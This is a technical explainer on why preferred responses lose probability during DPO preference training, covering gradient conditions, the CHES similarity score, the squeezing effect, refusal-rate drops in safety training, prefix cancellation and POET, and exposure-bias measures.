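If the log-probability of the preferred response falls by 10 nats and that of the rejected response falls by 15, the DPO loss drops exactly as much as if the preferred response had gained 5 nats and the rejected one had not changed. In the extreme, both probabilities approach zero. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes this tendency and proposes losses that resist it.

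Each DPO step pushes the preferred response up, but it also pushes the rejected one down through the same parameters, and the gradients show when the second push wins. Let $g^+$ be the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability, which is the direction in which changing the parameters raises it fastest, and let $g^-$ be the same for the rejected response. A DPO step moves the parameters along $g^+-g^-$. For a small step of size $\eta$, the log-probabilities change by roughly

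$$\Delta\log\pi(y^+)\approx\eta\left(\|g^+\|^2-g^+\!\cdot g^-\right),\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y^-)\approx\eta\left(g^+\!\cdot g^--\|g^-\|^2\right).$$

Subtracting the rejected response's change from the preferred response's change gives $\eta\|g^+-g^-\|^2$, which is positive whenever the two gradients differ, so the gap between the responses grows. But the preferred response becomes less likely whenever $g^+\!\cdot g^-$ is larger than $\|g^+\|^2$. This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and $g^-$ to be longer than $g^+$. For example, with $g^+=(1,0)$ and $g^-=(2,1)$, the preferred response's change is $-\eta$ and the rejected response's is $-3\eta$.

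Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the preferred responses makes the second condition easier to meet. A token's gradient tends to shrink as its probability approaches 1, so after SFT the preferred responses have small gradients, while an unlikely rejected response still has a large one.

In the Canberra example, all the lost probability went to "Sydney", but it is harder to trace with long responses. A paragraph with a log-probability of −100 nats has a probability of about $4\times10^{-44}$, so nobody sampling from the model would notice if it fell to zero. The drop matters only if other texts with the same behaviour also become less likely.

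### Following the probability through training

A developer can find where the probability goes by scoring texts beyond those in the training pairs. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, a public collection of responses from many models. For 500 of the training prompts, they added responses such as ChatGPT paraphrases of the preferred and rejected responses, good answers to other prompts, and the preferred response with its words shuffled. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, describes 14 types in all. Ren and Sutherland scored these texts with teacher forcing throughout training and plotted the average log-probability of each type.

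During SFT, the probability of the preferred response rose steadily, while that of its paraphrases rose at first and later fell. Under DPO, the probability of nearly every tracked response fell. The rejected response fell faster than its paraphrases, but the preferred response fell more slowly than its paraphrases, since the upward push acts directly on its exact wording. The probability lost by the preferred response therefore had not just moved to its paraphrases, which is bad for free generation because a paraphrase would have been a good output.

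At each position in the preferred response, Ren and Sutherland recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely token, given the true preceding tokens. The sum of these log-probabilities did rise, from −113 to −63 nats over eight epochs of DPO. By comparison, SFT raised the log-probability of the preferred response itself from −130 to −90 nats.

When a preferred response becomes less likely, the probability of the most likely token at each position can still rise. This shows that the model's predictions have become more concentrated, but not which responses have gained probability. The model predicts each of these tokens from the preferred response up to that point, not from the top tokens at earlier positions, so together they do not form a text that the model would write. The measurement also cannot distinguish between a model that strongly favours good tokens and one that strongly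 favours bad ones.

A developer can find where the probability went by sampling responses from both the trained model and the reference model, then scoring each response under both models. Over samples drawn directly from the trained model's distribution, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is a KL divergence, which cannot be negative, so these responses gained probability on average. By the same argument, samples from the reference model lost probability on average. Comparing the responses with the largest gains and losses shows what the model now writes and what it has replaced.

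It helps to measure these probabilities at several checkpoints, because the preferred response can become more likely early in training and less likely later, and early checkpoints alone would miss the decline. In Ren and Sutherland's runs, the preferred response's probability often rose briefly before it fell. *ACPO* (2026) found the same pattern in models that read both images and text: under standard DPO, the implicit reward of the preferred responses rose at first, then declined markedly after step 1,000.

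### One prompt and one token

Researchers had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, large datasets, long responses or the SFT stage. Razin and colleagues removed most of these possible causes by training on a single prompt with one-token answers.

Their explanation starts from the last step of a language model's computation. The network turns the text so far into a vector $h$, the hidden embedding. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary has its own vector $W_z$, called its unembedding. The token's score, or logit, is the inner product $W_z\cdot h$. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

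A DPO step moves the hidden embedding towards $W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}$, so any token whose unembedding points in that direction gains score. Razin and colleagues show that the preferred token's log-probability falls faster, or rises more slowly, the larger this quantity is:

$$W_{y^+}\!\cdot W_{y^-}+\sum_{z\neq y^+,\,y^-}\pi(z\mid x)\;W_z\cdot\left(W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}\right).$$

The first term is large when the preferred and rejected tokens have similar unembeddings. The second is large when tokens that are already likely have unembeddings that point in the direction of the update.

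An invented example with two-dimensional vectors shows how training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can make it produce "Yes". Suppose training changes only the hidden embedding $h$. One step adds to $h$ the difference between the unembeddings of "No" and "Never", which is $(1,0)-(2,1)=(-1,-1)$.

| Token | Unembedding | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
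| No (preferred) | (1, 0) | −1 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Never (rejected) | (2, 1) | −3 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| Yes (in no pair) | (−1, 0) | +1 | 0.10 | 0.46 |

The preference loss improves because "No" has gone from 17 times as probable as "Never" to about 126 times as probable. The two words share a negative meaning, so subtracting one word's vector from the other's mostly removes that meaning, and the resulting vector points towards "Yes".

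Something similar happens in real models. Razin and colleagues used prompts from the Persona dataset, which ask whether the model agrees with a statement. After one epoch of SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt and repeated this with ten prompts. The table gives the average probability of the preferred token before DPO and at its lowest point during training.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
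|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | a variant of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of "No", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of "Sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

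The variants differ only in capitalisation or a leading space, so a shift to them hardly affects the user. The largest fall in probability in the table, from 0.99 to 0.03, is harmless for this reason. The size of a fall is therefore a poor guide to how harmful it is. The harmful cases are those in which the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings.

Displacement also occurred in models trained without the SFT stage and in runs with IPO, so it doesn't require SFT or the particular form of the DPO loss.

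### A similarity score for whole responses

For longer responses, the hidden embeddings at each position matter too. Razin and colleagues derive a measure from them called the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Let $h^+_k$ be the hidden embedding from which the model predicts token $k$ of the preferred response, and $h^-_k$ the same for the rejected one. The score is

$$\text{CHES}=\Big(\sum_k h^+_k\Big)\cdot\Big(\sum_k h^-_k\Big)-\Big\|\sum_k h^+_k\Big\|^2.$$

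This has the same form as the condition for a falling preferred response, $g^+\!\cdot g^->\|g^+\|^2$, with summed embeddings in place of gradients. If the preferred response's embeddings add up to (2, 0) and the rejected one's to (3, 1), the score is 6 − 4 = 2, and the pair is likely to cause displacement. If the rejected sum is (1, 1), the score is 2 − 4 = −2.

The score is an approximation. In the exact result, each product of two embeddings has a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's prediction errors at the two positions. Razin and colleagues found that these coefficients were mostly positive in the models and datasets they checked, so they set every coefficient to 1. The theory also treats each hidden embedding as if training could adjust it freely, and it describes only the direction of change at one moment in training.

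To test the score, they sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES, took five subsets of 512 pairs ranging from the lowest scores to the highest, and ran DPO on each. The higher a subset's scores, the more the probability of its preferred responses fell, without exception, and in the subsets with low scores it rose. The inner product of the two responses' last hidden embeddings did not predict the fall, so a generic measure of similarity is not enough. Results were similar on AlpacaFarm and with IPO.

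Computing CHES takes one pass over the dataset and no training, but the raw score depends on response length. Most hidden embeddings in current models have positive inner products with each other, so a long rejected response adds many positive terms. As a result, pairs with high scores often have a rejected response longer than the preferred one. Razin and colleagues filtered data using a second version that corrects for this by dividing by the numbers of tokens.

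### When training on refusals lowers the refusal rate

Their most worrying result comes from an attempt to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more unsafe requests. Both models already refused most of the prompts in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. For each prompt, the model wrote two responses, and a separate model judged whether each was a refusal. A refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal, and a reward model chose between responses of the same type.

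After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. It fell by similar amounts on test prompts. Refusal was the only goal of this training, whereas safety training usually has to balance refusals against helpfulness.

The models began to comply with requests they had previously refused, in good part because of the training data. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so DPO was teaching the model to prefer one refusal over another. This is the same problem as with "No" and "Never", but with full responses instead of single words, and the log-probability of the preferred refusals dropped.

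Pairs of two refusals and pairs of two non-refusals generally had higher length-normalised CHES scores than mixed pairs. When Razin and colleagues trained on either kind of same-type pair alone, the refusal rate fell about as much as it had with the full dataset. So removing only the pairs of two non-refusals would not prevent the drop.

Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised the refusal rate. Adding a supervised term to the loss on the full dataset also prevented the refusal rate from dropping, but filtering increased refusals more. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked similarly, but when more were kept, the refusal rate fell again. Training on responses from a varied set of other models, with labels from human raters, avoided the problem without filtering.

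These results come from two fairly small models and one type of behaviour. Razin and colleagues do not claim that filtering by CHES helps with ordinary instruction following, where displacement may often be harmless. Discarding 95% of a dataset would also be a large loss for a developer who needs it to teach many different things.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland instead point to the downward push on the rejected response. In a softmax, pushing one token down changes the scores of all the others, which raises the probability of the token that is already most likely.

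The derivation is short. Suppose token $i$ has probability $p_i$, and a step of size $\eta$ lowers the log-probability of token $y$. The gradient of $\log p_y$ with respect to the scores is $1-p_y$ for token $y$ and $-p_i$ for every other token. Moving against it changes the scores by

$$\Delta s_y=-\eta(1-p_y),\qquad \Delta s_i=+\eta\,p_i\quad\text{for } i\neq y.$$

So a token with probability 0.80 gains twenty times as much score as one with probability 0.04. After the step, every token's new probability is

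$$p_i'=\frac{p_i\,e^{\Delta s_i}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{\Delta s_j}}.$$

The denominator is a weighted average of the factors $e^{\Delta s_j}$. A token gains probability if its factor is above this average and loses it if its factor is below. The most likely token other than $y$ has the largest factor, so it always gains probability.

Four tokens, A to D, have probabilities 0.80, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01. B is the preferred response and D is the rejected one. The third column shows the result of pushing D down with $\eta=1$. The last column shows the result of also pushing B up by an equal amount, as DPO does.

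| Token | Before | D pushed down | B pushed up and D pushed down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.890 | 0.639 |
| B (preferred) | 0.15 | 0.087 | 0.326 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.021 | 0.032 |
| D (rejected) | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

In the third column, D loses only 0.008 because its probability was already close to zero, but A gains 0.090, mostly from B and C. If the same step pushes A down instead, A falls from 0.80 to 0.74 and the other three tokens all gain. The squeezing effect is therefore strongest when the rejected response is already unlikely and the model strongly favours something else.

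DPO often pushes down rejected responses that are already unlikely. When the pairs come from people or other models, the model in training may find both responses unlikely. Every pair also starts with a reward margin of zero, so DPO at first pushes equally hard on every rejected response, however unlikely it is. The push weakens only as the margin grows. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) argues that in models that read images and text, the push often doesn't weaken enough for "easy negatives", where the loss is already small but the gradient from the rejected response remains large and noisy.

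The last column of the table shows a problem with this explanation, because B's probability more than doubles when both pushes are applied. The upward push on B adds $\eta$ to B's score and also changes the score of every token $i$ by $-\eta p_i$. This second change exactly cancels the $+\eta p_i$ from the downward push on D, so only the scores of B and D change. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that, with a single prompt, one-token responses and a fixed hidden embedding, DPO can never lower the probability of the preferred response. Ren and Sutherland derived the squeezing effect in this setting, so the effect alone cannot account for displacement there.

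Longer responses leave more room for squeezing. The cancellation happens only where both responses continue the same text. After they diverge, the rejected response's tokens follow text that isn't in the preferred response, so nothing offsets the downward push on them. Ren's thesis therefore treats the two parts of the DPO gradient separately, one for each text. Squeezing can then happen along the rejected response, but its effect on the preferred response still depends on how similarly the model represents the two texts internally.

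Ren and Sutherland's experiments fit their explanation fairly well. More SFT before DPO made the model's predictions more concentrated, and the probability of the tracked responses then fell faster during DPO. They also tried a counterintuitive remedy, running SFT on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO. This made the rejected responses more likely at the start, which should weaken the squeezing.

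With this extra step, the probability of the other responses fell more slowly during DPO. Before DPO, the new model's win rate against the baseline was 47% according to both ChatGPT and Claude. After four epochs of DPO on both models, it was 69% according to ChatGPT and 60% according to Claude. After six epochs, it was 67% and 54%. The improvement is evidence for their view, but the extra SFT also gave the model twice as many responses to learn from, which could have helped in other ways.

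The refusal experiment is harder to explain by squeezing, which is strongest when the rejected responses are unlikely. The models had written both the preferred and rejected responses themselves, so the rejected ones were not unlikely, yet refusal rates still collapsed.

### Pairs that differ in only a few tokens

An earlier explanation attributed displacement to similar wording in the two responses. According to Razin and colleagues, *Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024) showed in controlled settings that displacement can occur when the responses differ by only a few edits.

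Suppose two solutions to a maths problem are identical except for one wrong digit in the middle. The log-probabilities of the tokens before that digit cancel out in the DPO loss, so the loss does nothing to keep those tokens likely. At the digit, the loss favours the correct one. After it, both solutions contain the same tokens, but these follow slightly different text. DPO raises their probability in the correct solution and lowers it in the incorrect one. The model's hidden embeddings for the two versions are probably similar, so these updates interfere with each other, and the correct continuation can become less likely.

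A few shared words can matter a great deal, but edit distance was a poor way to find the pairs in ordinary data that make preferred responses less likely. When Razin and colleagues repeated their five-subset test on UltraFeedback with edit distance in place of CHES, the preferred responses became more likely in nearly all the subsets, and the few decreases were small.

Edit distance and the CHES score can disagree for two reasons. First, "No" and "Never" have no token in common, so their edit distance is as large as it can be for one-token responses, but they cause severe displacement. Second, if two responses are almost identical, the two sums in the CHES formula are almost equal and the score is close to zero. The gradients of such a pair nearly cancel, so the pair has little effect in either direction. Edit distance is still a reasonable first check for datasets of minimally corrected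 answers, which resemble the setting Pal and colleagues studied.

### Effects from other pairs

A preferred response can also become less likely because of training on other prompts. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a single DPO step on one pair made the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and it hardly changed unrelated responses. But it also made responses similar in meaning to the preferred one more likely. The paper calls this semantic spillover and suggests that it can cause displacement in larger datasets, where updates from one pair affect the responses in another.

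Razin and colleagues work out when preferred responses become less likely for one-token answers. This happens most obviously when one prompt's preferred token is another prompt's rejected token, but it can also happen without such a contradiction. Suppose one pair prefers "Yes" and another prefers "Sure" over "Never". If the two prompts have similar hidden embeddings, training on the second pair also raises "Sure" and lowers "Never" after the first prompt. If "Sure" was already likelier than "Never" there, it takes probability from "Yes".

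To narrow down the cause, a developer can take a few pairs whose preferred responses became much less likely and train a fresh copy of the reference model on each pair alone. If the preferred response still becomes less likely, the pair itself is the cause. If it becomes more likely, other pairs are probably responsible, and removing this pair or scoring how similar its two responses are will not help much.

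### Why some decline is expected

Preferred responses can become less likely even when nothing is wrong. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) argue that this should happen when DPO follows SFT on those same responses. The KL identity again explains why: over samples from the reference model, the average log-ratio is minus a KL divergence, so it can only stay at zero or fall.

Suppose a reference model gives one of two good answers, each half the time, and training changes their probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2. The first answer's log-probability rises by 0.47 nats and the second's falls by 0.92, so the average falls by 0.22 even though every sample is still a good answer.

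Rafailov and colleagues checked the prediction by training Pythia 2.8B to summarise Reddit posts. When they ran SFT before DPO, the implicit rewards of both the preferred and the rejected summaries fell while the margin between them grew. Without SFT, the average reward showed little trend, and the reward of the preferred summaries stayed above zero.

However, they do not treat the decline as harmless. If the probability of all the training responses falls, the lost probability goes to what they call extrapolated responses, which may not be good. The identity holds whether the model has improved or become much worse, so a developer cannot use it to determine which has happened.

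The identity also does not explain why the preferred refusals became less likely in the refusal experiment. Both the preferred and the rejected responses were samples from the starting model, so the identity applies to the two groups together. The preferred refusals could have become more likely while the rejected responses fell by a larger amount, which is what the developer would have wanted.

The identity provides a baseline. A developer can sample fresh responses from the reference model on the same prompts and measure how much their log-probability falls during training. If the log-probability of the preferred responses falls by about the same amount, the model may simply have moved away from its starting point. If it falls much further, training has made the preferred responses in particular less likely. SFT can distort this comparison by making the model memorise its training examples,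 so pairs outside the SFT data give a fairer test.

### Telling harmless displacement from harmful

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Which kind occurs depends on the task as well as the model. A request for a birthday message has many good answers, so probability can shift from one to another without harm. A maths problem has few correct solutions, so almost any displacement is harmful. Razin and colleagues suggest this may be why several earlier studies found that DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning.

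In safety training, a drop in the probability of one refusal might be harmless, because the probability can go to other refusals. In the experiment, the drop was harmful because the probability went to compliance instead. The refusal rate showed this, but the log-probability of the preferred responses alone could not have.

Theory only partly predicts where the probability will go. For single-token responses, the unembeddings indicate which other tokens will gain. For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a formula for how the probability of any given response will change, but its coefficients can be positive or negative, and they could not say in general which responses would become more likely. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) noted that a comprehensive analysis of how probabilities evolve under DPO was missing. In September 2026, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference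 Alignment* still cited similarity between the model's representations of the responses as a cause of these changes in probability suggested by recent work. Ren's thesis adds that researchers have also seen models drift away from the intended behaviour under GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that likewise lowers the probability of some responses.

For now, a developer has to look at the outputs. The simplest way is to sample responses to the same prompts before and after training and compare how often they show the preferred behaviour. If the preferred responses have become less likely but the behaviour is as common as before, the displacement is harmless for those prompts. If the behaviour has become rarer, the responses that replaced it can help to identify the cause. Responses with the opposite meaning suggest that the two responses in some training pairs were too similar, and the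 CHES score can help to find those pairs. Repetitive text, or answers that the model already favoured before training, fit the squeezing effect better.

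## Checking whether the model can start the preferred response

Sometimes a preferred response is missing from a model's samples because the model rarely writes the first few words, though it would complete the response correctly if given them. The response can still rank above an incorrect one, because likely tokens later in the text can make up for an unlikely one at the start.

### How a shared opening cancels

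Preferred and rejected responses often begin with the same words, like the two maths solutions that differed in one digit, and the DPO loss ignores this shared opening. To see why, write $s$ for the opening, and $u^+$ and $u^-$ for the rest of each response. By the product rule, $\log\pi(y^+\mid x)=\log\pi(s\mid x)+\log\pi(u^+\mid x,s)$, and likewise for the rejected response. Subtracting one from the other gives

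$$\log\pi(y^+\mid x)-\log\pi(y^-\mid x)=\log\pi(u^+\mid x,s)-\log\pi(u^-\mid x,s).$$

The probability of the shared opening cancels out for both the trained model and the reference model, so the reward margin and the DPO loss depend only on what follows the opening. The gradients on the opening also cancel, because the upward push from the preferred response exactly offsets the downward push from the rejected one. Training can still change the opening's probability through the model's shared parameters, but the loss doesn't directly push that probability up or down.

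Suppose the preferred and rejected responses first differ at token 50, and the trained model gives their shared first token a probability of 0.02. At token 50, it gives the preferred token a probability of 0.99 and the rejected one 0.001. If the remaining tokens are equally likely in both, the preferred response is 990 times as likely as the rejected one, a difference in log probability of $\ln(0.99/0.001)$, or 6.9 nats. The model ranks the pair correctly, but 98% of its samples start with some other token, so fewer than 2% can contain the preferred response.

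Raising the first token's probability from 0.02 to 0.9 would make the preferred response 45 times as frequent but would not change the DPO loss. The SFT loss on that token would fall from 3.91 to 0.11.

The cancellation is exact in DPO. SimPO, a related loss without a reference model, compares average log-probabilities per token, so the shared opening keeps a weight of $\beta(1/|y^+|-1/|y^-|)$, where $|y|$ is a response's length in tokens. If the preferred response is shorter, this weight is positive and training raises the opening's probability. If it is longer, training lowers that probability, even though the model must generate the opening to produce the preferred response.

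*APAO* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures a similar problem in recommender systems that represent each item as a short sequence of tokens and find recommendations by beam search. Beam search extends several partial sequences and keeps only the $K$ most probable at each step. It can miss an item whose total score ranks in the top $K$, because it drops the item if any of its partial sequences falls outside the top $K$ at its step. The paper compares beam search with a full ranking of all items and finds that the search discarded some of the overall top 20. Greedy decoding is the strictest case because it keeps only one partial sequence ($K=1$).

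### The reward-generation gap

Even when two responses differ from the first word on, DPO gives that word no special weight. Adding 0.02 nats to the log-probability of each of 300 tokens in the preferred response widens the log-probability gap between the two responses by 6 nats. Raising the probability of its first token from 0.02 to 0.9 widens the gap by only 3.8 nats, even though the model would then begin nearly every sample with that token. The 300 small gains hardly affect which token the model chooses at any one step.

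In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) named this kind of mismatch between the training objective and token-by-token generation the "reward-generation gap" and attributed part of it to early tokens. On UltraFeedback's test prompts, the model's uncertainty was highest at the start of a response and fell as it went on. The early tokens of the dataset's responses also had much lower log-probabilities than the average token, but the many later tokens outweighed them in the response's total log-probability.

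One experiment tested how early two responses diverge in quality. It took 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs, cut both responses off after $k$ tokens, and had a model complete each opening several times. A reward model then scored the completions. Those that began with the preferred response's opening scored higher even for small $k$. The difference grew as the openings got longer, but at a decreasing rate.

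As a remedy, Prefix-Oriented Equal-length Training (POET) cuts the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one and leaves the loss unchanged. If the preferred response has 400 tokens and the rejected one has 100, ordinary DPO can widen the margin anywhere in the 400 tokens, but with POET it has to do so within the first 100. Because lengths vary between pairs, training has to separate openings of many different lengths. However, an opening that both responses share still cancels out of the margin, and a pair of equally long responses does not change.

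A theorem supports the cut. It treats writing as a series of choices with a reward for each token, and values an opening at the reward collected so far plus $V^*$, the value an ideal model could still obtain from that point. By a result from Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues' *From r to Q*, the rewards of the first $k$ tokens add up to

$$V^*(\text{start})+R(k)-V^*(\text{after }k),\qquad R(k)=\beta\sum_{t\le k}\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

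where $\pi^*$ is the ideal model. Adding the future value $V^*(\text{after }k)$ removes the last term. Both responses start from the same prompt, so $V^*(\text{start})$ cancels when we compare them. The probability that the preferred opening wins is then $\sigma(R^+(k)-R^-(k))$, which is the DPO formula for the shortened responses. Training on openings therefore leads to the same ideal model as training on full responses.

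This holds only if the labels judge each opening by its future value under the ideal model. No ordinary dataset contains such labels, and nobody can compute $V^*$ in practice. POET reuses the label of the full responses and assumes that shortening them doesn't reverse which one is preferred. Xiao and colleagues tested this assumption by having a model complete the shortened response and comparing the result with the other response. The original preference stayed the same in 91.4% to 98.5% of cases, depending on the dataset and model.

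### What cutting to equal length achieved

The table shows DPO scores without and with POET. AlpacaEval 2 uses 805 varied instructions, and its length-controlled win rate corrects for judges' bias toward long answers. Arena-Hard has 500 technical questions. DeepSeek-V3 judged the answers on both benchmarks.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
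| Mistral-Base 7B | 12.9 → 24.7 | 10.6 → 17.7 | 11.2 → 14.6 |
| Llama-3-Base 8B | 16.9 → 28.4 | 14.4 → 21.4 | 18.6 → 25.5 |
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B | 65.9 → 70.4 | 63.3 → 58.2 | 36.3 → 29.1 |
| Gemma-2-Instruct 9B | 78.4 → 79.7 | 76.1 → 72.2 | 61.2 → 61.7 |

The largest gain was 11.8 points, for Mistral-Base. The raw win rate fell for both Instruct models, and Llama-3-Instruct also lost 7.2 points on Arena-Hard. Xiao and colleagues attribute the lower raw win rates to shorter answers, which judges tend to mark down. Llama-3-Instruct's answers did get about a fifth shorter on average, but that doesn't establish that its Arena-Hard answers were just as good, because the Arena-Hard score has no correction for length.

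In one experiment, the length-controlled score also fell, by 2.8 points. That experiment used SimPO and response pairs that a weaker reward model had labelled, so the two responses in a pair differed little in quality. The cut preserved the order in 93.8% of these pairs. Mistral-Base gained the most even though the cut preserved the order in only 91.4% of its pairs, so this percentage alone is a poor guide to whether POET will help. Xiao and colleagues note that the model they used for the Mistral check behaves differently from the models that wrote the responses, which makes the 91.4% figure less reliable. They also warn against using POET for tasks such as mathematics, where the decisive token may come at the end.

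It is unclear how much of the gain comes from better openings, because the cut also removes differences in length. SamPO corrects for length by computing the reward from a random subset of tokens, and does not favour early ones. It raised the length-controlled score of Mistral-Base from 12.9 to 22.4, while D²PO, which gives early tokens more weight, reached only 15.1. This suggests that much of the improvement comes from equalising length.

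Another comparison suggests a larger role for early tokens. Xiao and colleagues cut both responses to equal length, and DPO scored 24.7 with these texts and 23.5 with only their first quarter. The first quarter apparently held most of what the model needed to learn for this benchmark. When they instead kept the first quarter of each response's original length, DPO scored only 14.1.

The effect was largest in safety training, where the first few words often determine whether the model refuses. After training on pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, Mistral-Base gave safe responses to 45.2% of the harmful requests in AdvBench with ordinary DPO and to 82.1% with POET. For Llama-3-Base, the rate rose from 78.3% to 87.3%.

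### A model that stopped opening its reasoning block

Supervised training gives a clearer example of a model that keeps a skill but no longer starts to use it. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) trained adapters (small sets of parameters added to a frozen model) for Qwen3.5-9B-Base on the model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems. Sheikh trained one model once on each of 4,480 solutions, and another, called the drilled model, about eight times on each of 579 solutions. Sheikh then trained these two models and the untrained base model for twenty updates on everyday instructions, at three times the earlier learning rate.

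Each model answered the test's 221 competition problems in two ways. For free accuracy, the model generated the entire response. For forced accuracy, the software began the response with the marker that opens a reasoning block, and the model generated the rest.

After the instruction training, none of the 9B models opened the block on its own, and free accuracy fell to between 22.4% and 33.5%. Opening it for them had very different effects:

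| Model | Free accuracy before instruction training | Forced accuracy before | Forced accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 74.7% | 94.7% | 95.6% |
| Trained once on each solution | 94.1% | 94.6% | 94.7% |
| Drilled | 95.2% | 95.4% | 59.3% |

The marker contains no mathematics, so it cannot have given the models any part of a solution. The base model and the once-trained model could still solve the problems, and their only failure was that they no longer began to reason. The SLAKE model had the opposite problem, since it began its answers correctly but did not stop.

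The drilled model had a second problem. Even with the block open, it often stopped after a few lines or repeated itself. This was mostly not visible in free accuracy, where the drilled model was only 9.7 points behind the once-trained model. In forced accuracy, it was 35.4 points behind. A developer who measured only free accuracy would have concluded that the two models had the same fault.

The drilled model had not lost the skill either. A single update on new solutions raised its forced accuracy from 59.3% to 84.7%, and five updates closed almost the whole gap. So a low score with a supplied opening shows that the opening is not enough, but does not prove that the model has lost the ability.

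The effect of opening the block varied across Sheikh's tests. The 35-billion-parameter base model fell from 96.0% to 48.1% under the same instruction training even when the software opened the block. After a different stage trained the 9B models to give bare answers, the once-trained model still solved 74.2% of problems when generating freely, often by reasoning in plain text. A missing marker is therefore a reason to check the outputs, since the behaviour may persist in another form.

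### Dropping answers before they are finished

If a response goes wrong early, ranking the finished texts may come too late to help. *Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a sampler that writes sixteen answers in parallel, in blocks of 64 tokens. Each partial answer has a weight computed from the model's probabilities, and the weight falls most where the model was uncertain. When the weights become too uneven, the sampler discards answers with low weights and copies those with high ones.

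On 250 problems from MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 66.8% with one answer and 79.2% with the sampler. The sampler could have improved accuracy by dropping poor candidates during writing or by picking a good one at the end. To separate these effects, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues graded every finished candidate. They found that 78.9% were correct and that correct candidates held 78.8% of the total weight, so the final weights did not help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Because the two percentages stayed within 0.5 points of each other in all eleven measurements, across three models, the gain came entirely from dropping candidates before they were finished.

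Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that reranking finished answers by model probability should not be expected to help, but their experiment supports a narrower claim. Their sampler resets all weights to equal whenever it drops candidates, so the final weights cover only the text since the last reset, and by then the sampler has already dropped many of the worst answers. A full log-probability might still be informative for a set of ordinary, independent samples.

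### Measuring exposure bias

Exposure bias is one general reason early tokens might matter so much. After the model writes a poor token, it has to continue from it, which may make another poor token more likely.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, analysed exposure bias as a problem of imitation learning, in which a system learns by copying an expert. They showed that exposure bias makes errors accumulate and found that this lowers the quality of generated text. They also explained why perplexity doesn't measure this accumulation. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token under teacher forcing, so it covers only predictions that follow correct text.

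Their measure, excess accumulated error, compares the model with a teacher model that stands in for the expert. Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues (2026), in *DistillLens*, give the formulas in a later, slightly modified form. Let $p$ be the teacher, $q$ the model under test and $l$ the length of the text. The first quantity adds up how far the model's predictions are from the teacher's when the model has written the preceding text itself:

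$$R(l)=\sum_{t=1}^{l}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim q,\;y_t\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{q(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right].$$

The second, $\varepsilon(l)$, is the average of the same difference per token when the teacher has written the preceding text:

$$\varepsilon(l)=\frac{1}{l}\sum_{t=1}^{l}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim p,\;y_t\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{q(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right].$$

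Without exposure bias, the total error after $l$ tokens would be $l\,\varepsilon(l)$. The excess, as a percentage, is

$$\text{ExAccErr}(l)=\frac{R(l)-l\,\varepsilon(l)}{l\,\varepsilon(l)}\times100\%.$$

If a model is 0.1 nats per token away from the teacher on the teacher's text, the expected total over 100 tokens is 10 nats. If the total on the model's own text is 15 nats, the excess accumulated error is 50%. Plotting this excess against response length $l$ shows whether the problem gets worse with length.

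Dhakal and colleagues used the measure on small models they had trained to imitate larger ones. Their training method also matches the two models' intermediate layers, and it produced a smaller excess than ordinary imitation of the final output. Training a model on its own text is a common remedy for exposure bias, but the small models never did this, so the excess can be reduced in other ways.

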